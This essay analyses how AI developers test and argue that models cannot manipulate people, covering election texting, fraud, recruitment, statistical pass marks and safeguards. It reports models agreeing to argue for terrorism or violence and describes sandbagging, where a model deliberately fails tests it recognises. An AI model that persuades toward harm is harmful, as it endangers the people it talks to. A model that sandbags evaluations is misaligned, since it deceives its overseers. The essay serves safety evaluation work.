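Google's data and the experiments with expert persuaders both support a two-point limit on how far a texting campaign can move an election margin. Even if 49 percent of those who reply switch sides, a 1.7 percent reply rate moves the margin by only about 1.7 points.

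The data don't cover a secretly slanted assistant. The framework is about outsiders who misuse a model, and Google says background checks and access limits already deal with misuse by its own staff. Akbulut and colleagues also say that one-to-one conversations only partly address the manipulation of groups, so the data also leave out the swarms of fake accounts that worry Schroeder and colleagues.

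On radicalization, King notes that Google tests topics such as terrorism separately. The outside testers found few overtly harmful responses. This is evidence that the model usually declines, but it doesn't show that the model would fail if an attacker removed its refusals.

The finance experiments come closest to fraud. Participants thought they were trying out an investment platform, but the funds were fictitious and the AI promoted one of them. The AI raised the share of participants who staked their bonus by 10 percentage points. Its task was easier because the bonus was a gift of about a pound that they had just received. The measure also includes people who staked the bonus on a fund the AI had argued against. The 10-point increase is therefore not a success rate for fraud, but a developer could hardly cite it as proof that the model can't persuade people to hand over money.

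Neither study included anything like the fraud at Arup or an offer of money to betray an employer. Participants in the policy experiments could give up at most a bonus of about £3.

About half of the people who began on the other side of a policy question ended up on the AI's side, which makes it harder for a developer to claim that the model couldn't tip an official's close decision. But nearly a third crossed after reading six cards, so many of them can't have held their views very firmly. The published counts don't show how many people moved a long way, so we can't use them to judge how the model would do against a minister with a settled position.

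### What the threshold leaves out

Better experiments would not fix all of this, because the threshold itself is suited to threats against whole populations. It includes the word "systematically", which excludes a recruiter who succeeds with one employee in 1,000.

The threshold also refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording fits a chatbot that argues with voters, but it fits poorly when a fraudster has the model draft a message and sends it under an executive's name, since the victim may never knowingly interact with the model. Akbulut and colleagues state that they did not assess using a model to write material for other influence campaigns.

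Google's security advice also focuses on large-scale harm. In the 2026 edition of the framework, Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold because, it says, the harm would unfold slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Fact-checkers, journalists and rival campaigns do give an electorate some protection, but they can do little for a finance director who has ten minutes to decide whether to send a payment.

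That edition also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. It applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to AI systems that might escape human control, but not yet to manipulation. Google says it may add more areas. A lower tier for manipulation would suit the theft of one company's secrets or a $25 million fraud, neither of which is likely to count as severe on a national scale.

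In fairness, Google calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it "nascent", and says both may change substantially. It has also published enough information for outsiders to find the gaps.

### Other developers and regulators

OpenAI made the opposite choice when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Without a threshold, there is no inability claim to check. A developer can reasonably handle persuasion under other policies, but it should then say which policy applies when a chatbot talks an employee into leaking a password.

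Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is more useful to a reviewer because it reports both average shifts and success rates, and the reviewer can use whichever fits the threat.

European rules give one-person threats more weight. A developer who follows the EU's code of practice needs evidence about high-stakes decision-makers as well as about the public. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". That condition is about the severity of the harm, not the number of people harmed.

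### Tests of willingness to persuade

Some researchers avoid the ethical problem by measuring whether a model will try to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. One model plays the persuader, another plays the user, and a third checks each of the persuader's messages for attempts to persuade. The 600 topics range from "cake is better than pie" to abducting people for ransom, and include asking the user for full control of a computer system.

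Many leading models complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini urged a user to attack strangers with a wrench. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30 percent of cases on the worst topics. Ordinary GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 percent of the plainly harmful topics, depending on the type. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it almost never refused.

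This test can cover crimes that researchers could not ethically try to persuade volunteers to commit. It can also show whether a low score in a persuasion experiment reflects refusal or lack of skill. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2's average score alone would have suggested a lack of skill, when the model had mostly refused.

But a willingness test can't show how often people give in, because the "user" is another model. More attempts also don't necessarily mean more success. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8 percent when not, yet the two versions changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

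Kowal and colleagues argue that willingness matters most for serious crimes, because even a low success rate would do great damage. That is true, but it is a reason to strengthen safeguards, which their test measures best. After they told Google about their findings, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 became more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for the most extreme topics, though its ability to persuade may not have changed.

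### A stricter pass mark

Dassanayake and colleagues set a much higher standard for showing inability. They want complete attacks tested under realistic conditions on a wide range of people, using a model that doesn't refuse to manipulate and comparing it with human persuaders. To pass, the tests must show with 99 percent confidence that the success rate on each task is below 0.1 percent.

A set of ten tasks therefore requires 4,600 straight failures on each task, or 46,000 in total. A single success raises the requirement for that task to about 6,600 trials. A model can also fail the test while meeting the standard. If its true success rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, it has only a 10 percent chance of completing 4,600 trials without a success.

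Even so, a model that passes may be dangerous. At a success rate of exactly 0.1 percent, 1,000 independent approaches have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. An AI that works with a few thousand employees every day could make that many approaches in a week if nobody noticed. Keeping the chance of any success in 1,000 approaches down to 1 percent would require a success rate of about 0.001 percent, and proving that with the same confidence would take about 460,000 failures in a row.

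The developer should therefore start with the number of approaches the attacker can make and work back to the pass mark.

Dassanayake and colleagues also point out that a model may fail on purpose if it recognizes a test, which is known as sandbagging. This is a particular problem here because fooling the testers is itself a form of manipulation. One check is to add random noise to the model's internal parameters. The noise should steadily worsen performance, but a sandbagging model may briefly improve. They warn that no current method is fully reliable.

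### Repairing the claim

A developer who wants a claim to survive review can make these repairs in order, stopping when the evidence fits the threat.

1. Name the threat in the claim. "The model can't manipulate people at a severe scale" covers too much to test. "An outsider can't use the model to overturn a statewide election by texting voters" says who acts, on whom and by what means, and a reviewer can look for the numbers that would make it false.

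2. Publish the full distribution of answers in both groups, along with the share of people who moved further than some distance chosen before the test. Costello and colleagues' count of people who moved at least 40 points is a good model, though it needs a control group.

3. Count acts. The act should be as close to the harmful one as ethics allow, such as sending money to a dummy account, and it should count only if it is what the AI asked for. An opinion can stand in for an act only if the developer shows that the two move together.

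4. Match the participants to the role. A claim about payment fraud needs people who handle payments, and a claim about recruitment needs people with debts or grievances. The test should also take place in the countries where people will use the model, given how much the Indian results differed from the others.

5. Compare the model with skilled humans as well as with flashcards. In the contest with champion debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, gave the experts hours of live practice and a tool for rehearsing against the AI. A recruitment test should make its professional headhunters just as hard to beat. Matching them would not make a model safe, because it could do the work of thousands of them at once.

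6. Add incident data. Court cases, user logs and fraud reports cover rare events that no experiment is large enough to catch. They come too late for a model's first release, but a developer can use incidents involving earlier models, and should state in advance what kind of incident would make it withdraw the claim.

7. If none of this is enough, give up the inability argument and argue from safeguards. The framework lists the kinds of measure Google would rely on, including training the model to refuse, monitoring, checks on users' identity and bounties for people who find weaknesses. The developer then has to show how often determined testers get past them.

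Safeguards help by reducing the number of approaches. Suppose one approach in 1,000 succeeds and an attacker plans 200. The chance of at least one success is 18 percent. If safeguards stop 95 percent of the approaches, ten get through and the chance falls to 1 percent. Without safeguards, the developer would have to prove a success rate of 0.005 percent per approach to reach the same figure. With them, the developer has to show that a blocked attacker can't open another account and try again. A developer who lets anyone download the model can't make this argument.

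For manipulation, that evidence may be hard to find. The Gemini 4 Argon report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for manipulation.

### A weak claim and a better one

Here is a claim of the kind that developers are tempted to make, about an invented model called M:

> M is not persuasive enough to cause severe harm. In a study of 610 people, it was no more persuasive than our previous model.

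And here is a corrected version, with invented results:

> Texting voters with M would not let someone outside our company overturn a statewide election decided by two points or more. We removed M's safeguards and trained it to persuade. In the three weeks before an election, 4,000 voters talked with M and 4,000 with a neutral chatbot. Support for M's candidate was 3 points higher in the first group (95 percent interval: 0.8 to 5.2). If the effect were at the top of that range and 10 percent of voters replied, texting the whole electorate would move the margin by about 1 point. We will withdraw this claim if reply rates rise above 15 percent. We do not claim that M is unable to recruit an insider, radicalize a user, commit fraud or sway an official. For those threats we rely on our safeguards, which stopped 95 percent of attempts by testers paid to evade them.

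The corrected version is longer and makes a narrower claim. It also gives reviewers more specific points to challenge than "M is not persuasive enough" does, which is an advantage in a safety case. A reviewer could object that the voters were paid to talk, that stated support isn't a vote, or that 10 percent is too low for next year, and the developer could answer each objection with data.

It also separates two kinds of evidence that the original would have mixed. The election result comes from a model without safeguards, so it should hold even if someone steals M, whereas the 95 percent figure would then be useless.

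### Can anyone prove inability for one-person threats?

A developer could object that no model, however weak, could meet this standard, because no one can run 60,000 ethical trials of spy recruitment. By that logic, no one could have shown that the clumsy chatbots of the 1960s were unable to recruit a spy.

The old chatbots are easy to rule out as threats with what Dassanayake and colleagues call an indirect inability argument, in which the developer shows that a model lacks some skill the attack requires. They suggest three such skills: understanding its own situation, planning over many steps, and working out what other people believe and want. A program that loses track of a conversation after two sentences can't cultivate an employee for six months, and a few conversations are enough to show this. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this kind of argument weaker than a direct test, because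 a model might succeed without the missing skill. The argument is also getting harder to make. In the romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI kept up a friendship by text for a week, and 2026 models are far better at long tasks.

For current models, the complaint is largely correct where an attacker can cheaply approach many people. It is less convincing where the attacker gets only a few approaches, because a few dozen to a few thousand trials are then enough. The British study of political persuasion had almost 17 times as many participants as the 4,600 that Dassanayake and colleagues' standard requires. A large enough sample is therefore feasible for these threats, and the hard part is finding a harmless act that resembles the harmful one.

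A developer that cannot prove inability has to find another argument, as it would if a model did well on hacking puzzles. Failing to prove inability does not mean that the model is dangerous or that the developer must withhold it.

A developer may be unable to show that a model can't recruit insiders, but it can test the narrower claim that releasing the model adds little to the early steps of recruitment. To do this, it can run the trial with headhunters, giving half of them the new model and half a model that anybody can already download. If 3 percent of people reply to messages from the downloadable model, about 5,300 messages from each model would usually be enough to detect a rise to 4 percent. A null result would be evidence for the narrower claim, but it wouldn't prove that either model is safe.
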